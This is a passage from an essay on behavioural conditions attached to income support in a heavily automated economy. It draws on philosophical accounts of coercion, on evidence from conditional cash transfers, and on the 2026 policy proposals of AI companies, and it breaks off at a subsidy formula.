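# Behavioral conditions on income support in an automated economy, and the risk of coercion

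## What a behavioral condition is, and why automation raises the question

Income support is money that a state, public fund or other body regularly pays people to live on. A behavioral condition is a rule that makes this money depend on what a person does, such as looking for work, sending a child to school, undergoing sterilization or joining a volunteer scheme. Governments have attached such conditions to relief for the poor for centuries, usually for a minority of the population. If machines come to do most paid work, most people could need income support and be subject to these conditions.

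Most households now live on wages. Employers make demands too, and can dismiss workers who do not meet them, but a worker who dislikes one employer's terms can usually look for another employer, and no single payer controls the whole workforce's income. Transfers come from one treasury or fund, so a recipient who refuses its terms has no alternative payer.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives an economic argument for expecting such a shift. In its model, output requires physical capital (machines, computing hardware, robots) and cognitive work, which people or AI can supply. As long as some essential tasks need people, human work stays scarce and labor keeps a stable share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, labor's share tends toward zero and physical capital's toward one. Everyone can do cognitive work, but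 few people own much capital. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person holds everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of public stock. The model's result concerns shares of income, and it is less clear how many people would stop working, since some might accept any wage.

In this framework, the income of a person who owns no capital is after-tax wages *W* plus a transfer *T*, and the payer controls the fraction *T*/(*W* + *T*). If the person earns $3,000 a month after tax and receives a transfer of $1,000, the payer controls a quarter of their income. With wages of $300, the payer controls 77%, and with no wages, all of it. The threat to withhold the same $1,000 therefore weighs far more on a person without work, who has little or no outside income (what they would live on if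 they refused the condition).

Dependence on one payer is not new. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor the market values little, above all the elderly. Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI make this point in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), in response to a common worry about basic income: that a state might stop supporting its citizens once their labor had lost its value and they could no longer strike. That worry is about whether payments would continue, but a payer who can stop a payment can also attach conditions to it. Old-age pensions seldom depend on how the pensioner behaves, while unemployment benefits nearly always require a search for work. It is an open question whether legislators would come to see displaced workers as more like pensioners or more like the unemployed.

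### Conditions, eligibility rules and spending limits

A behavioral condition makes a payment depend on what the recipient does, while an eligibility rule is based on who a person is or what they earn, usually their age, residence or income. Restricting a program to the poor or to another selected group is known as targeting. A spending limit, such as a rule that food stamps cannot buy junk food, restricts how recipients use the payment but does not require them to do anything in return. An unconditional income is a regular payment that does not depend on the recipient's conduct, and a universal basic income is an unconditional income that goes to everybody.

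These lines blur in practice, as Guy Standing observes in *Conditionality and Human Rights* (2014). Standing, an economist and leading campaigner for basic income, opposes nearly all conditions. He cites Indian schemes that pay a large bonus for a girl who is still unmarried at 18. Being unmarried sounds like a status, but the bonus exists to influence a decision. An income test raises the reverse difficulty, since it may discourage people from earning more although nobody has asked them to earn less. A workable test is whether the payer is using the money to obtain a particular act. Alaska's annual oil dividend is mostly an eligibility scheme, because it goes to residents of the state, but Alaska withholds it for a year from residents whom a court has sentenced for a felony. That rule depends on conduct, although Alaska's motive is at least partly to punish.

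Standing sorts conditions by when the recipient must meet them:

- **Before receipt.** A young person must document a period of job search before the first payment arrives.
- **During receipt.** A family keeps its payment as long as its child attends school at least 85% of the time.
- **After receipt.** A student takes a grant and must later do a certain kind of work. The American TEACH Grant for future teachers turns into a loan if the graduate does not teach for four years in a shortage subject at a school serving poor families.

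The last of these is easy to overlook because the recipient already has the money. It can bind for longer than the others, since a person who changes plans incurs a debt.

Conditions also range from loose to strict. At the loose end, officials running a labelled cash transfer present the money as help with schooling but pay it without checking whether the child attends. Brazil's family allowance, Bolsa Família, lies in between. A family that falls short first receives a warning and loses money only after repeated failures. Both are soft conditions, which an agency announces but does not enforce, or enforces only after a visit or warning. At the strict end, a British claimant of unemployment benefit who misses a single appointment can incur a sanction, meaning that the payment is cut or stopped because the claimant did not meet a condition.

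Standing argues that a condition without a sanction is mere guidance, to which nobody could object on moral grounds. This seems right when recipients know that nothing will happen to them if they don't comply, but often they don't know. An announced rule can change what a mother does if she believes it is real, even if no official ever cuts a payment.

### Two bodies of experience

Population incentives are payments or penalties by which a state tries to change how many children people have. In the 1950s, Indian states began paying people to be sterilized. The practice reached its height during the Emergency of 1975–77, when the central government suspended civil liberties and officials had to meet sterilization quotas set by their superiors. Doctors sterilized about eight million people in 1976–77. From about 1980 to the end of 2015, China limited most urban couples to one child and many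 rural couples to two, paying stipends to parents who complied and heavily fining those who did not. Many governments now encourage births instead. Singapore penalized large families in the 1970s and has rewarded them since 1987. Hungary exempts mothers of four from income tax, and in 2025 China began to pay parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three.

Conditional cash transfers are regular payments to poor households on the condition that they do things such as send their children to school or attend a clinic. Mexico started its national program, Progresa, in 1997. Brazil merged several schemes into Bolsa Família in 2003, and by the early 2010s the program was paying about 13 million families, roughly a quarter of the population. By the mid-2010s, more than sixty countries had such a program, many of them with World Bank loans. Standing quotes the bank's definition of the required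 acts, "pre-specified investments in the human capital of their children", and objects that the conditions often have little to do with human capital.

These programs cover much of what a payer might ask. School attendance is a modest demand that a family can stop meeting the following year, and its defenders can say that it benefits the child. Sterilization is usually permanent, and a state that pays for it is mainly pursuing its own aim. Like the recipients in an automated economy, most people who accepted either kind of payment were poor and had little other income. The comparison is weaker politically, because poor villagers in India in 1976 had little say over the terms, whereas recipients who included former accountants and programmers would have votes, organizations and perhaps savings.

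### Four ways to share the income

Public discussion in 2026 has centered on four forms of universal redistribution. Following Trammell and Ho's taxonomy, the table sorts them by how much control citizens get over the capital that produces the income. The last column adds where a behavioral condition could be imposed.

| Form | What each person gets | Who holds the capital | Who could attach a condition |
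|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | Private owners, whom the state taxes | The legislature or agency that pays |
| Universal basic services | Free services, including food and housing | Private owners, whom the state taxes | The office that allocates the service |
| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets, and their dividends | The individual | Whoever sets the rules on access and sale |
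| Public (sovereign) wealth fund | A dividend, or services that the fund pays for | The state | The legislature or the fund's managers |

Strictly speaking, a basic income with a condition attached would no longer be a basic income. The table's first row describes a risk to the payment system, which would keep running after the rules changed.

Only parts of this exist. No country has a permanent basic income, as Growiec and colleagues note. Wealth funds have existed for longer, and Prospect contrasts two of them: Norway's supports a generous welfare state, while Alaska's pays each resident around $1,000 a year. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger one, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund, in a bill that Fortune (2026) dates to 18 June. It would give the public half of the biggest AI companies. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*,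 from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, puts the first dividend at 5% of the fund a year, or more than $1,000 for everyone in America, which is too little to live on. A condition on such a dividend would matter mainly to people without a salary.

A fixed payment would also soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, as Growiec and colleagues show, so a basic income must rise with capital income or output. They expect capital owners to lobby against such increases. Basic capital grows with the economy automatically, but it needs restrictions on selling and accumulating holdings to keep ownership from concentrating again. Trammell and Ho also mention limits on selling assets and on borrowing against future payments. These restrictions apply only to what people do with the money or the asset, and neither paper covers their wider conduct. Some writers see ownership itself as a protection,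 because a shareholder's dividend does not depend on next year's budget.

### What the AI companies have proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans in 2026 for sharing the income from AI. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes first slowing job losses, for example with wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If demand for labor fell permanently, he thinks long-term income support for much of the workforce would probably become necessary. He names universal capital accounts and a universal basic income that could be funded by taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax.

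Amodei proposes no behavioral conditions for recipients. Basic income has none by definition, and he does not say whether the accounts would have any. Later in the essay, he discusses the abuse of state power through autonomous weapons and surveillance, and warns that neither governments nor companies can safely be fully entrusted with AI. He does not consider that a government paying most people's income would gain a way to pressure them.

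The company's *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which accompanied the essay, is more detailed and does contain conditions. It matches its proposals to three levels of unemployment in the United States: about 5%, about 10%, and a level above any historical peak. At the first level it proposes capital accounts for all, with spending limited to retraining, relocation and similar costs.

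At 10% it proposes longer unemployment insurance, and monthly payments for basic needs to people whom the insurance no longer covers or never covered. New entrants to the labor market would qualify only after "some period of documented search". People who took jobs in shortage fields such as child care, elder care or infrastructure would receive more. New entrants would therefore have no unconditional floor, although the supplement resembles the bonus in a floor and bonus design, in which enough to live on is unconditional and only an extra sum depends on behavior. Displaced workers reach the payments by exhausting unemployment insurance, and federal law already requires claimants to look for work.

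For the third level of disruption, Anthropic lists basic income, AI wealth funds, workers' equity and larger capital accounts as candidates. It attaches no conditions to them and says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies. It also favors public spending on care and community jobs, which would keep work available "for those who want it". But the first measure it discusses is an automatic extension of unemployment insurance. In Anthropic's description, people at this level of disruption search for work for years, and some eventually stop. Under present rules, those who stop would lose their benefit. The framework does not propose suspending the search requirement, so this existing rule would be the strictest condition in the plan.

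OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposes a Public Wealth Fund as its main way of sharing income. The company calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, by Nathan Gardels, quotes a passage in which the fund's returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", whatever their starting wealth. Limiting payments to citizens is an eligibility rule that would exclude resident foreigners. The passage neither sets conditions on conduct nor rules them out, and it leaves the fund's financing to policymakers and AI companies.

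Two other ideas in the paper come closer to conditions. According to Quartz, income support, wage insurance and cash payments would start automatically when job displacement passed set limits, and wind down as the labor market recovered. That trigger depends on the economy rather than on anything a recipient does. The company's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, also includes direct support "recognizing caregiving as economically valuable work". Paying people for giving care sets a behavioral condition as defined here, although the payment could equally be called a wage. The effect would depend largely on whether a person who gave no care had something else to live on, and on who would check the care, neither of which the summary covers.

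OpenAI has not made these ideas more specific since. In June Altman and Pachocki, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), promised everyone an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity from AI but did not specify a payment. In September the company's *The Participation Economy* (2026) still described the April proposals as options that governments and communities might reject. The separate OpenAI Foundation, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, wants to work out which institutions would administer such schemes and what risks they might create. Other authors have gone further and proposed payments in return for study, volunteering or other approved conduct. Legislatures, not the companies, would write the final rules, and most legislatures already require people of working age to look for work in return for support.

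## Philosophical arguments: when a conditional payment coerces

A payer who attaches a condition to income support makes a proposal that the recipient can refuse. Philosophers disagree about when such a proposal coerces the person who accepts it, and most of their debate goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Kiener, in the *Coercion* entry of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers the essay still the most important modern work on the subject.

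Nozick held that one person coerces another when the first credibly announces a consequence that makes some action less attractive, and the second gives up the action at least partly to avoid that consequence. In his view, threats can coerce people, but offers normally cannot. A threat is a proposal to make people worse off if they refuse, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they comply.

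The wording of a proposal does not show whether it is a threat or an offer. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, from a company selling a life-saving drug. To classify a proposal, one compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the situation they would have been in without the proposal. A passerby who refuses a robber gets hurt, which is worse than an ordinary walk home, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who refuses to pay a travel agent gets no holiday but is in the same position as before, so the agent has made an offer.

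Nozick also thought that a threat coerces only if the victim gives in. On his analysis, a woman who refuses sterilization and loses her income has been threatened but not coerced. Others, including Grant Lamond, treat coercion as a technique that someone can use even if the victim refuses. Their view seems better for benefit rules, because the people who refuse and go without the benefit often lose the most.

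### Two baselines and one payment

Nozick noted that the baseline can be what normally happens or what morally ought to happen. His example is a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Where the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

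The recipient does not always prefer the moral baseline. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses Nozick's case of a supplier who regularly sells an addict a dose for $20 and then demands a disagreeable task as well. Morally, the supplier ought to sell no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, and the new demand is a threat compared with that arrangement.

Suppose a woman earns $300 a month and the state tells her, "be sterilized and receive the monthly payment" of $1,000. If she refuses, she will have $300. Whether this same proposal is an offer or a threat depends on her baseline. If the payment is a gift, her baseline is $300, so she loses nothing by refusing and the state has made an offer. If the payment is already due to her, her baseline is $1,300, so refusing leaves her $1,000 short and the state has made a threat.

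If the baseline is what normally happens, whether the condition is a threat or an offer can change over time. Suppose the state had paid everyone $1,000 unconditionally for years and then added the condition. Current recipients would be losing money they had reason to expect, so they would face a threat. Someone who turned 18 a year later would never have received the unconditional payment. After a generation, the condition would be normal, and the threat would have become an offer without any change in the rule. Established expectations deserve some protection because people plan around them, but this baseline seems a poor guide to a program that may last for decades.

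Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion remains the standard treatment, therefore preferred a moral baseline. In his two-part test, the payer must propose to leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, usually by violating a right, and the recipient must have no reasonable alternative to giving in. *Coercion* (Garnett, 2018) illustrates the first part with two pharmacists, an example taken from Wertheimer. One runs a private shop and charges $50, a fair price, for a medicine that the customer urgently needs. The other has a public duty to dispense it free and demands a $50 bribe. Both customers have little choice but to pay, but only the second can justly demand the money back, because that customer already had a right to the medicine.

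The second part of the test excludes threats that a person could easily defy. If the state withheld $1,000 that was due to a woman with a large salary, it would wrong her, but she could refuse the operation and sue, so on Wertheimer's test her consent would probably be valid. Garnett's view is stricter. He describes a rich traveler who pays a customs officer $100 to prevent the illegal seizure of a necktie that would cost $110 to replace. The traveler could easily have borne the loss of the tie, but Garnett thinks he still has a claim to his $100. On both views, the consent of the woman with only $300 to live on is invalid if the payment was due to her.

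Zimmerman objected to any definition of coercion that depends on prior rights. If we have to settle whether a worker has a right to better terms before we can call a wage offer coercive, he argued, the word is no longer useful by the time we can apply it. He also thought that such a definition misses why coercion is wrong, which is that it reduces freedom. His first objection fits the debate about benefits, where much of the argument over whether conditions coerce is really about what the state owes. But that makes the question of entitlement unavoidable without showing that it is the wrong question.

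One can object to the sterilization payment without deciding whether recipients are entitled to the benefit. Kiener describes a view on which a proposal can be illegitimate because of what it links together. Reporting a crime is legitimate, for example, but threatening to report it unless the offender joins a clinical trial is not. American constitutional law contains a similar idea. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may deny a person a benefit he has no right to, but not "on a basis that infringes his constitutionally protected interests". Nolan's *The Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine and Mandating Norplant for Women on Welfare Discourse* applied this doctrine in the 1990s to proposals to require mothers on welfare to use Norplant, a long-acting contraceptive implant. A judge can apply the doctrine without deciding whether welfare is a gift.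 However, it covers only constitutionally protected interests, and a requirement to volunteer or study might not infringe any of them.

An encyclopedia article on *Population Ethics* instead bases coercion on how much the person stands to lose. It defines coercion as the use or threat of physical force or severe deprivation to make people do what they normally would not, and counts requiring poor citizens to be sterilized before they can get a job or necessary food as an example. The definition fits common opinion about this extreme case, but it covers offers as well as threats, which Nozick and Wertheimer would not accept.

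### Whether an offer can coerce

Joel Feinberg argued in 1986 that some offers are coercive. In his example, a millionaire will pay for the treatment that would save a poor woman's child, but only if she has sex with him. She has no right to his money, and he did not cause the illness. Feinberg still thought the offer coercive, because the millionaire arranges her options so that she must either comply or suffer something unacceptable.

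The usual reply is that adding an option cannot reduce anyone's freedom. The child was going to die before the millionaire appeared, and the mother can still refuse and be in the same position as before. Feinberg's account also has awkward results because it relies on how much pressure the person feels. An extremely tempting offer can count as coercive, and so can a trivial threat to someone with an unusual fear.

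Zimmerman made a narrower case that offers can be coercive. Suppose that a destitute person on an island can survive only by accepting starvation wages. If the employer merely found the person there, the wage is an offer, though perhaps an exploitative one. If the employer has been preventing people from building boats, Zimmerman would call the same wage coercive, because the worker would have had a better option without that interference. Critics respond that the coercion lies in blocking the boats, not in the job offer. On either view, it matters for income support whether the payer has also closed off other ways to make a living. A company that sells machines that do a person's former job has changed that person's prospects, but this is ordinary competition and is hard to equate with preventing people from building boats.

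Voigt (2017), in *Too poor to say no*, accepts that in one sense an incentive takes nothing away, but argues that it raises the cost of whatever the recipient would otherwise have preferred. A psychiatric patient who dislikes the side effects of a long-acting injection could once decline it without losing money, but when a clinic pays patients to accept it, declining means giving up the payment. This alone proves little, since every job offer raises the cost of leisure in the same way. The concern is more serious when the people who design a condition know little about the lives of those who must meet it, which Voigt suspects is common.

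I think a better objection is that the usual reply treats the situation before the offer as fixed. That is reasonable for the millionaire, but a legislature that drafts a conditional payment has normally also considered paying the same money without the condition. From a recipient's point of view, the condition removes an option that the legislature could have left in place. Supporters can answer that the unconditional version would never have passed. Voigt notes that voters who see poverty as a personal failing are more willing to fund people who seem to be earning their support. This gives a sympathetic legislator a good reason to vote for the conditional payment, but it doesn't affect whether recipients can afford to refuse it. *Just Bargains* adds a longer-term worry, that a class of consensual deals can reinforce the bad circumstances that made each deal attractive.

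Garnett thinks the two sides are using one word for two things. Coercion can be a wrong that makes a deal invalid, and for this Wertheimer's rights-based account is broadly correct. It can also be something bad in a person's life, namely having to serve someone else's purposes because there is no tolerable alternative. Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, call this second thing coercion as subjection. It occurs when three conditions hold:

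1. The person complies because this is the only way to avoid something they consider unacceptably bad.
2. Somebody else has deliberately brought about their compliance by helping to make this so, for example by making the offer.
3. The other party's reasons are not ones that also move the person to comply.

The woman with $300 a month meets all three if she cannot live on that sum. She accepts in order to eat, the state has made the operation her only way of getting the money, and the state wants fewer births while she does not. A requirement that children attend school may be different. A mother who wants her child educated and needs the money shares the payer's aim, and to that extent she is not subject to a foreign will. If she thinks the school is dangerous, she is subject to one. The same condition can therefore subject one recipient and not another, which makes a general rule hard to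 write. It also means that the payer should not claim a shared purpose without asking the recipients.

Garnett observes that competition weakens subjection, because a worker with two acceptable job offers depends on neither employer. A person with a single payer lacks that protection, even if the payer is considerate.

### Undue inducement and exploitation

Research ethics committees, which approve medical studies, often use "coercion" for several different problems when they judge payments to poor people. Millum and Garnett give the example of a drug trial that pays $100 in an area where most people live on less than a dollar a day. The local committee considers this coercive and wants a much smaller payment. Millum and Garnett also cite a survey of committee members, researchers and others, in which 42% of respondents were very concerned about substantial payments and only 4% about token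 ones.

An offer is an undue inducement when it is so attractive that it distorts how a person weighs the risks of accepting. Exploitation occurs when one side uses the other's need to get an unfair share of the benefit. The table distinguishes both from the two forms of coercion and applies each concept to the sterilization payment.

| Problem | In the sterilization payment | Is consent valid? | What would help |
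|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion by threat | The state withholds money already due, and the woman cannot live without it | No | Paying the money unconditionally |
| Coercion as subjection | The money is a gift, but she cannot afford to refuse it | Not invalid for this reason alone | Another acceptable source of income |
| Undue inducement | The sum makes her misjudge a permanent operation | No, if her judgment fails | More time and information, or a smaller sum |
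| Exploitation | The state pays a pittance because she is desperate | Usually | A fair sum |

A threat to withhold what is already due invalidates consent because nobody should have to give something up to keep what is theirs, and the person who made the threat cannot rely on an agreement obtained that way. Undue inducement invalidates consent because the offer makes someone decide irrationally by their own values, which consent is supposed to express. Exploitation is a wrong in the terms of a deal, which the exploited person may understand perfectly and be right to accept. Canceling the deal could leave that person worse off.

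These diagnoses can call for opposite remedies. A committee that fears undue inducement will reduce the payment, which makes things worse if the real problem is exploitation. Millum and Garnett argue that reducing the payment doesn't reduce subjection either, because subjection depends on how bad it would be to refuse. Someone who would do dangerous work for a dollar a day is as subject to an employer as someone who would do it only for $100. Millum and Garnett suggest paying more to compensate for the loss of freedom, and they regard some studies that involve subjection as praiseworthy, such as one that gives life-sustaining drugs to HIV patients who have no other access to treatment and collects their samples in return.

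The evidence for undue inducement is thin. In two experiments that Millum and Garnett cite, the size of the payment did not change how people perceived the risks of a hypothetical study. In another study, volunteers who said they had joined mainly for money understood the consent form better than the rest. These findings concern one-off payments for taking part in research, some of it hypothetical, so they are weak evidence about a lifelong income offered in exchange for an irreversible operation. They do suggest that poor recipients reason soundly and that their main problem is usually a lack of alternatives.

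In *Strings Attached* (2012), the political theorist Ruth Grant treats incentives as a form of power, like persuasion and force, and so thinks they need justification even when both sides agree to the deal. She judges an incentive by whether its purpose is legitimate, whether people can respond to it voluntarily, and how it affects the character of those involved. A payment for school attendance easily passes the first test, while a payment for sterilization fails it if the state's reason is that it wants fewer poor people. The character test covers harms that the other accounts leave out. Standing, in *Behavioural Conditionality*, warns that steering people with rewards and penalties can infantilize them, and Voigt worries that conditions aimed at the poor mark them as irresponsible. Grant does not rank the three tests, so two people could apply them to the same program and disagree.

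### What the payer owes the recipient

Whether the sterilization payment, or a payment with milder conditions, is a threat depends on whether the recipient is already owed the money. Millum and Garnett assume that medical researchers have no prior duty to give participants cash, but say that research for a government may be different, because a government can have specific duties toward the people it studies. A treasury that provides most people's income has such duties much more clearly than a hospital does.

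The main philosophical argument for conditions is that people who receive income support owe a fair return. Stuart White argues in *The Civic Minimum* (2003) that people who claim a generous share of what others produce should make a decent productive contribution if they can, because otherwise they live off other people's work. He thinks this duty holds only where the economy is otherwise reasonably just, with adequate opportunities and a decent reward for those who contribute. Where it holds, a person who can work but chooses not to has no right to the full payment, so a work condition takes away nothing they were owed.

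White's qualification covers Voigt's objection. She argues that people who are unfairly disadvantaged should receive help as compensation. Demanding something in exchange is like charging someone for the return of their stolen bicycle. Supporters of conditions have to show that recipients got a fair start, which is hard to show of the poorest people in any country.

Lawrence Mead, an American political scientist, defends work requirements on paternalist grounds. In *Beyond Entitlement* (1986) and later work, he argues that many poor adults accept the value of work but fail to live by it, and that programs should direct them firmly. Standing, a critic of Mead, reports that Mead wants benefits to be mean enough, and workfare onerous enough, that people opt out of welfare. A paternalist can accept that recipients are owed the money and still defend the condition, because it is supposed to be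 good for them. The argument therefore depends on whether the condition does benefit recipients, and on whether officials are entitled to decide that for them.

Under Standing's paternalism test, a policy is unjust if it imposes controls on some groups that it does not impose on the freest people in society. If parents on low incomes must prove that their children attend school, rich parents should have to prove it too. This is a good test of consistency, and it exposes rules that rest on suspicion of the poor. Standing goes too far in also claiming that a right must be unconditional to be a right, because employees have a right to wages only after doing the work.

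Philippe Van Parijs takes the opposing view in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He argues that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources and to inherited technology and capital, since nobody now alive created them. He extends the claim to scarce good jobs, which pay more than is needed to get someone to take them. A basic income pays out each person's share. On this view, people who would rather surf than work are living on their own share of a common inheritance, and a payer who demands work in return resembles the public pharmacist who asks for a bribe.

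Even if this argument is right, it may not cover the whole payment. Suppose that $600 of the woman's $1,000 is her share of common wealth and the other $400 is a gift. Her baseline is then $900 a month, because she has $300 without the payment. A state that withholds the full $1,000 when she refuses the condition leaves her $600 below that baseline and has made a threat, but if it withholds only the $400, she stays at her baseline and it has made an offer. Nobody knows how to calculate her share precisely, and people would disagree widely about it.

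In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), Karl Widerquist defines freedom as the power to say no, meaning that a person can decline to serve others and still meet basic needs. People without property lack this power because the law keeps them off the land and resources they might otherwise have lived on. The state enforces these property rules, so it cannot claim it had no part in their poverty. Its role resembles that of the employer in Zimmerman's example who prevents people from building boats. Widerquist concludes that the state owes everyone an unconditional income large enough to live on.

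One can object that almost nobody in a modern country could live off unclaimed land, and that property rules have made most people much richer than they would otherwise be. This objection weakens the claim that propertyless people have lost a good living, but it does less damage to the claim that they need a reliable income before their agreement to anything means much. On Garnett's account, a bonus for approved conduct paid on top of such an income floor does not subject anyone, because people who refuse it still have an acceptable life. Whether a payment counts as a floor depends on how much is enough, and recipients and the treasury may disagree about that.

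### If human labor is no longer needed

Automation would weaken White's argument the most. A duty to contribute makes sense because contributions are useful to somebody and a burden on those who make them. As long as people must do some necessary work, those who do it can fairly complain about others who could share it but refuse. If machines took over half of all paid work, the complaint would still be fair, but it would support a smaller contribution from each person.

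In Growiec and colleagues' limiting case, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, so no overburdened workers would remain to complain about the burden. Owners would pay most of the taxes. They may object that the state is taking their property, but that is a different argument from fair return, and most of them would not be working for their income either. A legislature that required volunteering from people on public payments but not from people living on dividends could not justify the difference by reciprocity.

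Some defenders of conditions would say that the duty shifts from paid work to care, study or civic activity. This is plausible for care, since many people may still want other people to look after them. But if that care is needed, shareholders have the same duty as everyone else, and a bonus might attract enough carers without threatening anyone's livelihood. Study mostly benefits the student, so it is odd to call it a return to the rest of society. Tasks that an agency invented to keep people busy would give nothing back to anyone.

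Mead's argument for paternalism would hold up better under automation, because it never depended on what the work produced. People without jobs might do badly for lack of structure and purpose, and a rule that got them out of the house could help. But Mead wanted to hold a minority to a norm that most adults already followed. If most adults lived on public payments, officials would be choosing a way of life for the majority, including people who had organized their days well by themselves.

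Conditions on childbearing fit the fair-return argument least, because having fewer children is not a service to others in the way that nursing is. One could argue that it is a service when a fund divides a fixed sum per head, since each birth then slightly reduces everyone else's share. But if people have a claim to a share of common wealth, the new child has that claim too, regardless of what the parents agreed to.

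## Economic theory: the case for conditions, and why they bind the poor hardest

Economists usually compare a conditional payment with the same amount paid without conditions, and in the textbook case no family does better because of the condition. Das, Do and Özler (2005), in *Reassessing Conditional Cash Transfer Programs*, imagine a household that divides its income between schooling and everything else, and a state that pays it extra if it buys at least a set amount of schooling. A family that already buys that much collects the money and would have done equally well without the condition. A family that would have bought less can shift its spending to qualify, which gains it less than unconditional cash would, or stay out and gain nothing. Fiszbein and Schady (2009), in *Conditional Cash Transfers*, a World Bank report that broadly favors such programs, also treat unconditional cash as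 the "theoretical default". Anyone who wants a condition therefore has to explain what goes wrong when families choose for themselves.

### Parents who invest too little

One argument for conditions is that parents spend too little on their children's schooling and health. Fiszbein and Schady think this can happen because parents underestimate the value of schooling, keep putting off the effort, or put their own comfort now ahead of the child's income later. Economists call the last of these incomplete altruism. Some evidence for it comes from South Asia, where girls get much less schooling than boys even when the return to a woman's schooling is at least as high. Parents there pay dowries for daughters, who then move to their husbands' homes, so the parents see little of the return.

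A condition influences such parents by lowering the cost of school. Suppose a child could earn $30 a month. Sending the child to school costs the family $30 in lost earnings, even if the family receives $20 in unconditional cash. If the $20 depends on attendance, school costs the family only $10. The family is richer under either scheme, but the conditional payment changes its behavior more.

The main danger of conditions is that the payment can bribe parents into a mistake. Where the teacher rarely turns up or the clinic is unsanitary, they may have been right to stay away. The families in greatest need may also be the ones who cannot comply, because the clinic is too far away or they need the child's help in the fields.

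Most causes of underinvestment also have a milder remedy than conditions. In a study that Fiszbein and Schady describe, eighth-graders in the Dominican Republic put the return to secondary school at a quarter to a third of its measured value. When researchers told them the true figure, graduation among those who had underestimated it rose by six percentage points. If families keep children at home because they are poor and cannot borrow, unconditional cash solves the problem. Incomplete altruism is harder to remedy this way, because the parents decide and the child bears the loss, but that argument cannot justify a rule about an adult's own volunteering or study.

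Automation would weaken the case further. Economists measure the return to schooling mainly in wages, and that return would shrink if machines did most paid work. Education would still have other benefits, but officials would find it much harder to show that parents had misjudged them.

### Benefits to other people

Families may make good choices for themselves without considering the benefits to others. Das and colleagues describe a program in western Kenya that gave schoolchildren free deworming pills. Untreated pupils in the same schools and pupils in neighboring schools also benefited, and the researchers thought the gain to others could exceed twenty times the program's cost. When the price of the pills rose slightly from zero, use fell by 80%. Parents weigh the benefit to their own child, so the state has a good reason to give the pills away, or even to pay families to take them.

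However, this reasoning supports a payment equal to what the act is worth to other people. It does not justify making a family's whole income depend on the act. If an evening of volunteering is worth $50 to a neighborhood, a $50 reward gives people the right incentive. If they would lose $1,000 by not volunteering, some will volunteer even though the burden on them far outweighs the benefit to others.

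Das and colleagues also describe conditions that serve only to sort the poor from the better off. Officials who cannot tell who is poor can require a task that richer people will not bother with, such as road building. This sorting is expensive because participants give up other income, which was worth about a third of the transfer in Argentina's workfare program, Plan Jefes y Jefas. Sorting would also lose its purpose in an economy where nearly everyone needed support.

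### What voters will pay for

The political argument for conditions can hold even if the conditions may do recipients no good in themselves. If voters are more generous to people who seem to be earning their support, as Voigt suggests, a larger conditional payment can be better for the poor than a smaller unconditional one. Fiszbein and Schady cite laboratory games in which players tolerate an unequal split more readily when the advantaged player earned that position in a quiz. They also report that in Brazil the left accepted the conditions of Bolsa Família as a restatement of citizens' rights, while the right saw them as an enforceable contract.

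The direct evidence is weaker than this suggests. Zucco, Luna and Baykal (2020), in *Do Conditionalities Increase Support for Government Transfers?*, ran survey experiments in Brazil and Turkey and found conditional transfers only marginally more popular than similar unconditional ones. The difference was substantially larger among better-off respondents and among those prompted to think of themselves as unlike the recipients. Even a small gain among opponents could decide a close vote. *Who's in for no strings?*, a 2019 experiment in Spain, also offers supporters of conditions some encouragement, since people who supported a basic income did not prefer it to means-tested alternatives.

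Most voters in these three countries did not live on such payments. If they did, fewer would see recipients as a different kind of person, and a majority would be voting on rules for itself. That should make burdensome general conditions less popular. It would do much less to protect an unpopular group from conditions aimed at conduct the majority disliked, since most voters would not expect those conditions to affect them.

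### Work that the market no longer rewards

In principle, a work requirement normally leads to a wage. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, consider what should happen when it no longer does. They imagine a planner who wants the greatest total well-being and can allocate work and income directly. The planner gives everyone the same income and assigns more work to people who produce more. As machine output grows, people gain less from the extra goods that human work provides, so the planner phases work out, starting with those who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. Present work requirements do nearly the opposite, because they fall on the people employers value least.

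Some people would want to work even if their labor had no market value, and they need no rule to make them do so. Korinek and Juelfs see a case for public encouragement in only two situations. Work may benefit others, for example through social ties or political stability, or workers may overlook some of the benefit to themselves. A lonely person who drifts through unstructured days might be happier in a job but fail to see it. In simplified notation, the right subsidy for an extra unit of work is

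*s* = (*E* + *M*) / *u*′(*c*)

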